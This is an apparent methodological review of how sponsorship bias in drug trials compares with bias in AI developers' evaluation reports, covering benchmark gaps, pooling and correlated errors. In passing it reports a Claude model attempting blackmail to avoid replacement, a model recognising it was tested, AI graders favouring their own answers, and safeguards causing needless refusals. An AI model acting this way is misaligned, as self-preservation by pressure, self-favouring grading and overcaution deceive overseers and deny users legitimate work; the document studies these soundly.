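Part of the disagreement comes from counting trials as "favourable" or unfavourable, because a small shift in the estimated effect can move many trials from one category to the other. We can illustrate this with the earlier example of a drug with a true odds ratio of 0.67, tested in trials the size of the maker's, by assuming that sponsorship exaggerates the effect by the same proportion each time.

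| Ratio of odds ratios | Odds ratio the trials find on average | Trials with a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.93 | 0.62 | 64% |
| 0.88 | 0.59 | 73% |

Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 corresponds to the third row. A ratio of odds ratios of 0.93 lies well inside the interval that Nejstgaard and colleagues found for all eight studies, so the two reviews are compatible even though only one found a clear association. The example is idealised, since real trials vary in size and many are far from the borderline. Conclusions can drift even further because authors choose how to word them.

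Confounding by drug and outcome explains more of the apparent funding effect. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) compared effect sizes in three leading medical journals without matching the trials by drug. An odds ratio above 1 favours the treatment. When patients were analysed in the groups they had been randomly assigned to, the odds ratio averaged 1.74 in company-funded trials and about 1.3 in the others. The gap was much wider for surrogate outcomes, stand-ins such as a blood measurement (3.72 against about 1.6), than for outcomes that patients would notice (1.50 against 1.27). Some of the apparent effect of funding may therefore come from what companies choose to test and measure. Oostrom found the same kind of selection in psychiatry, where companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker comparison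 drugs, but a sponsorship effect remained after matching.

The label "commercial" can also hide bias, because rival companies want opposite results. A trial of Effexor against Prozac counts as commercially funded whether the money came from Wyeth, which made Effexor, or Eli Lilly, which made Prozac. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) covers trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Among the industry-funded trials, the odds of a significant result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times as high if its own maker had paid, though the confidence interval runs from 4 to 93. For two diabetes drugs, *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* reports less favourable results when a competitor sponsored the trial.

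If an analyst groups all company trials together, such biases may partly cancel and leave an average near 1. Oostrom avoided this by recording sponsorship separately for each drug. The effect was 0.25 standard deviations in pairs where every trial had industry funding, and 0.16 in pairs where at least one trial had no industry funding.

The studies also differ in how many unpublished trials they include. A meta-analysis that includes trials from regulators' files should show a smaller gap in results between funders than one limited to journals, even if the companies behaved identically.

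### What each side can claim

Bero's side has some evidence that a trial's methods section leaves out something relevant. In psychiatry, trials of the same drugs with similar visible methods had different published results depending on the sponsor, and Cochrane's standard ratings did not pick up the difference. There is less evidence for marking down every company-funded trial by the same amount, since funding itself had no detectable effect in the 2023 review.

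Sterne can point out that company trials were at least as well run as the others, and that much of the difference in Oostrom's data seems to come from unpublished trials. A reviewer who found those trials would not need a funding item to correct for them. But the Cochrane reviewers found no difference between company trials and others in ratings for selective reporting, so the tools of the time were poor at detecting Sterne's main worry. ROB-ME came out only in 2023, and we can't tell from these studies whether it does better.

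The contrast between 0.88 and 1.06 gives some support to judging a funder by its control, but COMFIT's preliminary 0.90 is a reason to wait. In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, their guidance on writing trial protocols, Hróbjartsson and his colleagues themselves call it "debatable" whether funding matters less than the funder's influence, and they see no consensus on how much conflicted funding is too much. Oostrom's results don't show which matters more, because the definition of sponsorship covers everything from paying for the whole trial to having a tie with one author. The results do support asking who decided whether to publish.

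Statisticians can use these estimates in their models. Dividing the maker's odds ratio of 0.44 by 0.88 corrects it to 0.50, and the pooled result of the two-trial example moves from 0.53 to 0.58. That change is modest, but 0.88 is an average. A reviewer correcting a single trial would also need to know how much the bias varies between trials, which the confidence interval doesn't show. Oostrom's estimate would justify a larger correction, of about half the drug's advantage, at least for older antidepressant trials. All these estimates come from drug trials in people, and the effect reverses in some animal studies, so a reviewer of AI tests could use the method but not the numbers.

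The fall from 0.22 to 0.07 supports the case for registration. It is consistent with Kaplan and Irvin's finding that a smaller share of large heart trials succeeded after 2000, but both findings share the weakness of comparing one period with another. Across medicine as a whole, Ramagopalan and colleagues still found that registered trials reported significant results more often when industry funded them. Most of the registered antidepressant trials that Oostrom counted had no results in the data, so registration alone had not made their findings available.

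## Do developers' results differ from outsiders', and in which direction?

To correct a developer's score, a reviewer needs to know whether it is probably too high or too low, and by roughly how much. Drug research doesn't establish even the direction, because company-funded animal experiments can make a drug look worse.

### Animal studies of statins

Krauth, Anglemyer, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, collected 63 studies of whether statins reduce the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries of rabbits, mice and other animals. Across the 49 studies they could pool, the average benefit was 0.73 standard deviations in those with some industry funding and 1.99 in those funded only by other sources. The gap remained when they compared only blinded studies, and when they compared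 only studies that accounted for every animal.

Although the industry-funded studies had weaker results, their written conclusions favoured the statin more often, in 18 of 19 studies (95%) compared with 21 of the 28 studies with other funding (75%). This difference was just short of statistical significance.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company benefits from modest results in animals, because they stop it from spending money on human trials of a drug that will fail. Once human trials begin, it benefits from impressive results. If that is right, the bias at each stage favors the results that help the company.

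Macleod (2014) offers another explanation in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?* He thinks industry's animal research is probably more rigorous, while academics gain most from a single striking paper. Bayer's scientists found inconsistencies in 43 of 65 published studies they tried to repeat, and Amgen's could replicate only six of 53. If he is right, the university results were too high and the industry results were closer to the truth.

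The other explanation is that academics left disappointing experiments unpublished. Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero (2015), in *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies*, used a method that estimates how many small, unfavourable studies are missing and fills them in. This lowered the estimated benefit from 1.99 to 1.25 in studies without industry funding and from 0.73 to 0.58 in industry-funded studies, removing about half the gap. They warn against treating the method as a true correction. They also found no significant difference between funders in studies of statins' effects on bone, though only six of those studies had industry funding.

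The interest explanation has a further weakness. Many of these studies appeared when statins were already on sale, and, as Macleod notes, companies had by then spent most of the money on human trials. A company in that position has every reason to want favourable conclusions and little reason to want weak results. The statin studies therefore show that a reviewer can't assume company results are always more favourable, but they are only weak evidence that companies' interests explain the direction of the difference.

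### Which way a developer's interest pushes

For AI, a reviewer can at least work out what a developer stands to gain from each result.

| Claim | What the developer gains | What it could gain from the opposite result | Likely error in the published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its new model is capable | Sales and investment | Little | Score too high |
| A rival's model, or its own older one, is less capable | A more impressive comparison | Little | Score too low |
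| Its model lacks a dangerous capability | Fewer costly safeguards and no delay to the release | Publicity for the model's power, and sales to security customers | Depends on the threshold |
| Its safeguards block harmful requests | Reassured customers and regulators | Little | Protection overstated |
| Its safeguards leave harmless requests alone | Fewer annoyed customers | A reputation for caution | Needless refusals understated |
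| Its model behaves well | Trust | Attention for its safety research, and a reputation for candour | Usually, problems understated |

The direction of bias is harder to predict for dangerous capabilities because the developer's incentive can change when a model crosses a threshold. Once the developer has accepted the stricter category and paid for the precautions, a higher score does it little harm and may help sales. OpenAI had already graded GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so its further hacking results are more likely to be too high than Anthropic's weapons results for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic placed below the threshold.

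Reviewers should write down which way they expect a developer's score to be biased before they look at it. Otherwise they can dismiss a low score as evasion and a high one as publicity, and no result could count in the developer's favour.

### Capability scores

The prediction for ordinary capability tests is that developers will report higher scores than outsiders, but few models have scores from both. Reuel and colleagues found scores for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Only outsiders had reported scores for 383 of these models, only the developer had for six, and both had for 12.

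Reuel and colleagues flag a result when scores from different organisations are more than 5% apart, which happened for six models. The flag does not show which score was higher, and neither score has to come from the model's developer. In their example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The two organisations may have tested different models, since Llama 3.2 came in several sizes. About 98% of the MMLU-Pro results lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, which makes such gaps very hard to explain.

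Epoch AI made a cleaner comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. It took the best model it had tested from each of several developers and compared the developer's score for that model with Epoch's.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
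| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

Six of the seven developers' scores are higher, and the average difference is 1.1 points, though none of the differences is statistically significant. If developers' scores were equally likely to be higher or lower, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

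The significance test was also weak. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points are about what one would expect from chance in the choice of the 198 questions, but both sides used the same questions, so that chance affected them equally. A test that accounted for this could detect smaller differences. Even so, a bias of about a point on this benchmark would matter little to most readers.

A broader comparison, SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a larger gap. Across 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, developers' scores averaged 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

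This is close to what a reviewer needs for the bias-adjusted analysis, in which m is the expected bias and t is the uncertainty about it. The average gap of 5.0 points gives m. If the 194 pairs were independent, the width of the interval implies that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Subtracting a plausible amount of chance variation leaves a t of about 10. A developer's single score of 80, with a standard error of 2, would then become 75, with a 95% interval from about 55 to 95. So even a fairly precise estimate of the average gap is little help in correcting any one score.

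The 5.0 figure should be treated with caution. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* presents a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0. The researchers used a language model to determine which names referred to the same model and, sometimes, whether two test setups matched. Their own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a tendency to select reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a developer reported its model's score at the highest reasoning effort and the outsider tested it at a lower setting, the developer's score would be higher without any exaggeration.

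Outsiders sometimes report higher scores than developers do. Reuel and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats gathers scores that developers report, so the lower score probably came from the developer.

### Separating bias from setup and error

Differences in setup can account for a large gap. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings but could not tell which ones were responsible, since evaluators often don't report them.

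Even simple tests are run in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several programs that give a model multiple-choice questions. The programs word the instructions differently, and their default temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, also varies. Some use 0.5, while OpenAI's uses 1.0.

Developers may have good reasons for using their own setup. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that public testing programs can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. The developer's own program therefore falls back on whichever of A, B, C or D the model assigns the highest probability. This measures knowledge more fairly but also tends to raise the score, so a fair comparison requires scoring rivals' models the same way.

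Mistakes in a benchmark can also change scores a lot. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a test that marked "5 dollars" wrong because the expected answer was "$5". DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom of a group of models on uncorrected benchmarks and near the top after corrections. Such errors don't consistently favor developers, so they should add to the uncertainty about the bias without changing its expected direction.

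Differences in setup are hard to separate from bias when a developer tries several setups and reports the best. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search or sort it. The researchers ran each model with many plausible prompts and found that most developers had reported a score above the median across those prompts. They say this need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. This resembles the best-of-many problem on Chatbot Arena, except that here the developer chooses among prompts for one model.

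Users also have trouble reproducing published scores. In *When Models Meet Users* (2026), about half of 12 online discussions of benchmarks were about this problem, which often occurred even with the developer's recommended settings. People who reproduce a score easily have little reason to post about it, so these discussions don't show how common the problem is.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a practical remedy in which an outside auditor runs both the developer's setup and a standard one and publishes both scores. Suppose a developer reports 80, and the auditor gets 78 with the developer's setup and 72 with the standard one. The setup accounts for 6 points of the 8-point gap. The other 2 could be due to chance, a different version of the model or a lucky run that the developer chose to report.

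The auditor should then test a rival's model both ways. If the rival also gains 6 points from the developer's setup, the setup helps both models equally, and readers can still compare them. If it gains only 1 point, the setup favours the developer's model. The setup may still be legitimate for a customer who will use the model with it, but the comparison no longer shows which model is better in general.

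### Dangerous capabilities

If developers' interests determine the direction of the difference, developers whose models are below a threshold should get lower scores than outsiders on tests of dangerous capabilities. The published cases fit this prediction, but they are few and most are old.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives two examples in which developers reported lower scores than other testers did. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic scored its newer model at 0.24, so changing the tester made about ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Researchers also repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation,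 and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta was still right that the model lacked dangerous hacking skills, but its evidence for this was poor.

A developer can find a gap of this size in its own results. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Both scores may be correct, because they measure different things. A model that solves a task on 10% of tries has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. The score that allows several attempts is the better measure if a user could try repeatedly and recognise a success, as a hacker often can.

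Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the gap can be but not how large it usually is. Outsiders may also be more likely to publish a repeated test if they get a higher score, because a dangerous skill that the developer missed is newsworthy. Recent pairs of developer and outsider scores are scarce, and METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic supplies few because it relied so much on the company's own information.

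A company can also report low scores without meaning to deceive. Elicitation takes staff and computing power, and the company may put more of both into tests that help sell the model. A reviewer could check for this without an outside test by comparing the tools, attempts and computing budget behind the company's advertised coding scores with those behind its tests of dangerous coding skills. If the model got ten attempts in the advertised tests and only one in the tests of dangerous skills, without a good reason, that would be evidence of bias. The comparison works well for AI research and hacking because they draw on skills that developers also advertise.

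High scores are also stronger evidence about a model's skill than low scores. If a model breaks into a test system, it has the skill, unless the test was faulty or the model had seen the solution. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have got the model to use it. A developer could get a low score just by trying less hard, but to get a high score it would need a model that could do the task or a test that was too easy. The reviewer should therefore widen the interval further upwards than downwards, even when the developer's motives are unclear.

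### Safeguards and conduct

Outside tests of safeguards are weaker evidence of the direction in which developers' and outsiders' results differ, because the outcome depends heavily on which version of the product was tested. If an outsider had tested only SecureBio's early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely refused, the findings would have contradicted the system card even if every figure in the card was right.

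OpenAI and Anthropic removed part of this problem in 2025 by testing each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but that they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on a test of factual accuracy.

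Neither company's findings uniformly favoured its own models, which is evidence against a strong bias towards making a rival look bad. But each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be fair, or at least polite. A rival without such an arrangement might behave differently. Each company also mostly used its own tests, so the exercise doesn't show whether the two would have scored the same model differently on the same test.

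Developers do publish unfavourable results about their own models' behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test scenario, a Claude model had tried to blackmail the people who planned to replace it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay complained that the system card gave this only a few lines, and Anthropic later published a separate study of the behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 had recognised that it was being tested.

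A reviewer can generally give a developer's admission of a problem more weight than a reassuring result, since developers have little reason to invent problems. But the developer may have found more problems than it published, so the admitted ones are best read as a minimum. A developer that admits a problem in one system card may also leave it out of the next. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on one biology test were so high that the test could no longer rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, the company used the test again for its next models and reported that they were below the test's threshold, without repeating the warning.

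### Comparing a model's score in its maker's table and in a rival's

Oostrom estimated the effect of sponsorship by comparing trials of the same two drugs under different sponsors. AI developers often print rivals' scores beside their own, which suggests a similar study. For each model and benchmark, a researcher would compare the score in its maker's table with the score in a rival's:

score = b × (1 if the reporter made the model, 0 if not) + average for this model on this benchmark + adjustment for the reporter's setup + error

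Here b is the average advantage a model has in its own maker's table. Suppose two developers have each tested their own model and the other's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Table by A's developer | 80 | 70 |
| Table by B's developer | 74 | 76 |

Model A leads by 10 points in its own developer's table and trails by 2 in the other developer's, a difference of 12 points. If the two developers favour their own models equally, each adds 6 points to its own model's lead, so b is 6. Comparing the leads cancels out the real difference between the models and any feature of a setup that helps both equally. The comparison can't show whether a developer exaggerated its own score or made too little effort with its rival's model.

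The method fails if the developers copy each other's scores. Both tables would then show 80 for Model A and 76 for Model B, and b would be zero however much each developer had inflated its own score.

Developers often copy comparison scores from other reports. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores in 22 of the reports, and had rerun the models they compared against under one setup in only eight. Only eight reports included any test by a third party. Language models classified the reports and agreed fairly well on these items, but no person has yet checked their work. The sample excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT, which rivals can't download. Copying is probably at least as common in reports on those models, as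 Anthropic's own practice suggests.

A researcher could use only reports in which the developer reran its rivals' models. Mistral 7B, for example, reports rerunning all the comparison models with the developer's own testing program. But eight such reports would be a small sample, and perhaps an unusual one, because a developer may be more willing to rerun a test if it expects to do well.

Comparing developers' scores with those of a single outsider would be easier. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compiles 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks, with a source for each score. One outsider, Artificial Analysis, has tested models on 13 of those benchmarks with its own program. Lin and Lin used the data to study how to rank models and did not report whether developers' scores were higher than Artificial Analysis's. Someone could now calculate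 this, although developers used conflicting setups on 38 of the 148 benchmarks.

The rival-table design works best when every party scores every model, as some researchers have arranged with AI graders. *K-Bench* (2026) had three language models grade answers to scientific requests without telling them which model had written each answer. Two of the graders were also being tested. For each of these two, the researchers measured how much higher it scored its own answers than other models' answers, then subtracted the same gap in the other graders' scores. By this measure, Grok 4.5 favoured itself by 0.11 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other graders gave it 8.15 and 8.29.

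*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) describes a similar exercise with 11 models that can interpret images. All 11 favoured their own conversations, by 2.6 points on average, and the weakest model gained 12.9. A model may recognise or prefer its own style, so these results show nothing about its developer's intentions. But a developer that grades with its own model could unknowingly introduce this bias into its results. A reviewer can check for this by asking for scores from a second grader made by another company.

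None of these comparisons can detect a test that a developer ran and left out of its report. To simulate this problem, Lin and Lin took an older, almost complete set of scores for 30 models, deleted three-quarters of the scores, and ranked the models again. Models moved by an average of 3.7 places when scores were deleted at random, and by 5.0 places when high scores were much more likely to be kept. Developers' published scores could therefore match outsiders' exactly and still mislead readers about which models are best.

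## Can results about AI models be pooled as trial results are?

A pooled result can badly mislead readers if the reviewer has rushed the earlier steps. For this reason, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) begin the Cochrane handbook's chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* with a section called "Do not start here!" The same warning applies to a reviewer who has gathered dozens of scores for an AI model and is tempted to average them.

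A weighted average is informative if the studies address much the same question about the same thing, their errors are unrelated, the reviewer knows which studies exist, and each study produces a number with a standard error. To adjust for sponsorship bias, the reviewer also needs some studies by people who don't share the sponsor's interest. Medical evidence often fails to meet these conditions. According to Deeks and colleagues, most Cochrane reviews contain too few studies to show reliably why results differ. Evidence from AI tests usually falls further short, though some of the gaps would be easy to close.

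### Tests that share a name

A random-effects model lets the true effect differ from study to study, but the studies must still measure related things. Two AI tests may not measure related things even if they have the same name.

Results reported for the same test sometimes come from different questions. In November 2025 Anthropic revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, replacing the model's scores on the public puzzles of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 with scores on a semi-private set. It also corrected its account of the model's training, which had included puzzles from the public test set. A reviewer who had copied the first scores might have pooled results on puzzles the model had partly seen in training with other people's results on new puzzles.

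More often, evaluations use the same questions but differ in how they are run and scored. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models on 48,662 questions. They examined each step between the question and the score, including the prompt, the limit on answer length, the software that extracts the answer from the model's text, and the scoring rule. Changing one step could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

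One benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The scoring software then searched the error messages for answers and found a few correct letters by accident, which gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark excluded from the score any answers that its software couldn't read. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and because both were correct, it scored 100%. Its score across all 1,000 questions was 0.2%.

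A random-effects model can't correct such results. The average of 0.3% and 81.4% is about 41%, which is wrong for GPT-5.4 under either setting. The reviewer has to find the fault and discard the bad score, and benchmark documentation is often little help. For 44 of the 72 settings that Berriche and colleagues checked, the documentation either gave no value or disagreed with the released software.

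They then reran the models with settings as uniform as the benchmarks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark, and the average score rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1 and 33 points. Part of the rise may reflect more lenient scoring, since the new software accepted correct answers in unexpected formats. Still, the faults mostly made the models seem to know less than they did, and in a test of dangerous skills, such faults would make a model look safer than it is. These benchmarks mainly test knowledge and analysis, not the ability to carry out break-ins, and Berriche and colleagues don't claim that the faults are equally serious in other fields.

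The choice of grading model, by contrast, barely mattered. GPT-5.4 had graded all the answers, including its own, so Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the stored answers of the other nine models, including GPT-5.4, on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of about 437,500 verdicts. No model's score changed by more than 0.22 points, and the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). The largest change was in GPT-5.4's score, which was slightly higher when it graded itself. In K-Bench, where graders judged the quality of open-ended scientific answers, self-preference was large enough to affect the ranking. The cybersecurity questions had known answers, so the grader only had to find the model's answer and compare it with the correct one. A reviewer can therefore worry less about the grader in tests with known answers.

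If one team runs every model through the same well-checked setup, the results are comparable and pooling other teams' results may be unnecessary. An average may also be the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose one team gets a model to score 60 on a test of dangerous skills, and another team, using poorer prompts, gets the same model to score 40. If the higher score is valid, the model can reach it, and a pooled score of 50 would understate the danger.

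### Models that change

A drug is the same molecule in every trial, but developers replace their models within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. A team that spent three months testing the June models would have published after version 5.1 came out.

Even the name of a current model may cover more than one system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some requests that customers sent to Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the safeguards that redirect requests target topics such as cybersecurity, so a hacking test would probably trigger them much more often. An outsider could therefore publish a score for Fable 5 that partly measured Opus 4.8.

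The reports change as well. Two days after publishing the June system card, Anthropic corrected the setting it had reported for Fable 5's best result on the Vending-Bench benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". A reviewer needs to record which version of the card a score came from.

In principle, though, a model could be more stable than many medical treatments. Surgery varies with the surgeon, but anyone who keeps a model's files and settings can test the same model years later. Researchers can already do this with open-weight models. Developers of closed models would have to preserve each tested snapshot and let outsiders use it.

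Reviewers can carry some results forward from one version to the next. If testers found a dangerous skill in the June model, its successors probably have it too. Anthropic reported, for example, that the 5.1 models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. But if testers looked for a skill in June and didn't find it, reviewers can infer much less about the November model. Evidence of danger therefore stays useful for longer than evidence of safety, but pooling the versions would treat the two alike.

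### Twenty tests that count as two

Inverse-variance weighting also assumes that errors in different studies are unrelated. Drug trials usually recruit different patients, so their chance errors are unrelated even if a shared sponsor biases them all. When a developer runs 20 tests on a model, it often uses the same snapshot, staff and software for all of them, so a weakness in any of these can affect every score.

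In an extreme case from the cybersecurity audit, Qwen3.6 scored about zero on all five tasks of RedSage-Bench, which have 30,000 questions in total. The benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off while it was still writing out the reasoning that comes before its answer. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish, its scores rose by 81 to 90 points. A reviewer who had only the original scores would have seen five results that agreed closely and had tiny standard errors, although all five were wrong for the same reason.

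The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose each of n tests has an error with variance s², and r is the correlation between the errors of any two tests. The variance of their average is:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent tests, r is zero and the variance is s²/n. The number of independent tests that would be as informative as the n correlated ones is therefore:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

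For 20 tests with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 5 tests are worth | 20 tests are worth | 100 tests are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A developer's tests can't provide more information than 1/r independent tests, no matter how many it runs. In the earlier bias-adjustment example, ten developer-run tests shared one uncertain bias and r was 0.9, so together they provided about as much information as 1.1 independent tests.

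In practice nobody knows r. A reviewer can't estimate it from a developer's own scores, because an error common to all the tests shifts the scores together and so doesn't make them disagree. Estimating r requires results from several teams. Until those exist, a reviewer can repeat the calculation with different values of r and see whether the conclusion holds. Cochrane warns reviewers about a similar mistake in trials with several treatment groups, where counting some patients twice "increases precision spuriously".

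Adding benchmarks may not add much variety either. Berriche and colleagues found that a single scale, running from weak models to strong ones, accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks, so the tasks provide little evidence about 23 separate skills. The 95% figure is not r, however, since stronger models may really be better at everything.

Tests of different companies' products can also share errors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used AI agents, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If two agents run on the same model, a tendency of that model, such as recognising tests, could distort the results for both.

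### No list of tests

To judge what is missing, a reviewer needs a list of the tests that were run, and nobody has one for AI. The closest thing is usually a list of published results, which takes a lot of work to compile even for one area.

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, researchers searched from July to October 2025 for evaluations on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They found 186 reports that developers had published with their models, in addition to the 248 mostly outside sources mentioned earlier. They scored each for detail, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one described well enough to understand. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

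The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers scored developers' reports on all seven topics, including those a report did not cover, but they found outsiders' studies by searching for each topic. An outsider who didn't study privacy would not have received a zero for it. The scores also measure only how fully a source describes an evaluation, so a bad test can earn a 3 if it is described well.

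A reviewer can learn more about missing results from the changes over time. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The two quarters cover different sets of models, but individual companies' reports also tended to become less detailed. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". The researchers interviewed only ten people, so this may not be typical. If it is, companies are omitting results because the results would make them look bad, and omissions of that kind bias an average most.

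Developers disclose even less about agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of these. Across all 30, Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five. They focused on tests of the finished agent because its tools and memory can create risks that a test of the underlying model would miss.

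These counts describe what developers had disclosed by the end of 2025, not what they had tested. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that nothing existed. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Drug reviewers have the same problem with side effects. Deeks and colleagues note that when a trial report doesn't mention a side effect, readers can't tell whether no patient had it or nobody measured it.

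### Outsiders with a different version

On some topics, only the developer has the data, so outsiders can't produce results to compare with the developer's. Outsiders can measure bias in a model's answers, for example, but can't find out how many people labelled its training data or what they were paid.

Access to dangerous capabilities is limited for a different reason. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and access to Mythos is restricted. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for the newest version of Mythos. Most other outsiders can test only Fable.

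Fable and Mythos can score differently even when the same company tests them. In a table for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap happens to be almost as large as the average gap that SPAR Research found between developers' and outsiders' scores. A reviewer who compared Anthropic's score for Mythos with an outsider's score for Fable could mistake the effect of the safeguards for exaggeration by the company.

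In this case Anthropic had published both scores, so a reviewer could adjust for the difference. Developers could publish both scores for every benchmark that outsiders are likely to run, but that would not help with tests that the safeguards block entirely, such as requests for help with a weapon.

### Claims that nothing was found

Pooling requires each study to produce an estimate and a standard error. Many capability tests produce both, as do trials that randomly assign who may use a model. A reviewer could pool those trials much like drug trials if they used comparable models. But the main safety claims often take another form, such as a report that testers looked for a failure and didn't find it.

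Such a claim can still give an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large.

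| Tests without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases would therefore be much stronger evidence if it came from 1,000 cases than from 100. Even 1,000 tests without a failure would not rule out thousands of failures in a widely used model.

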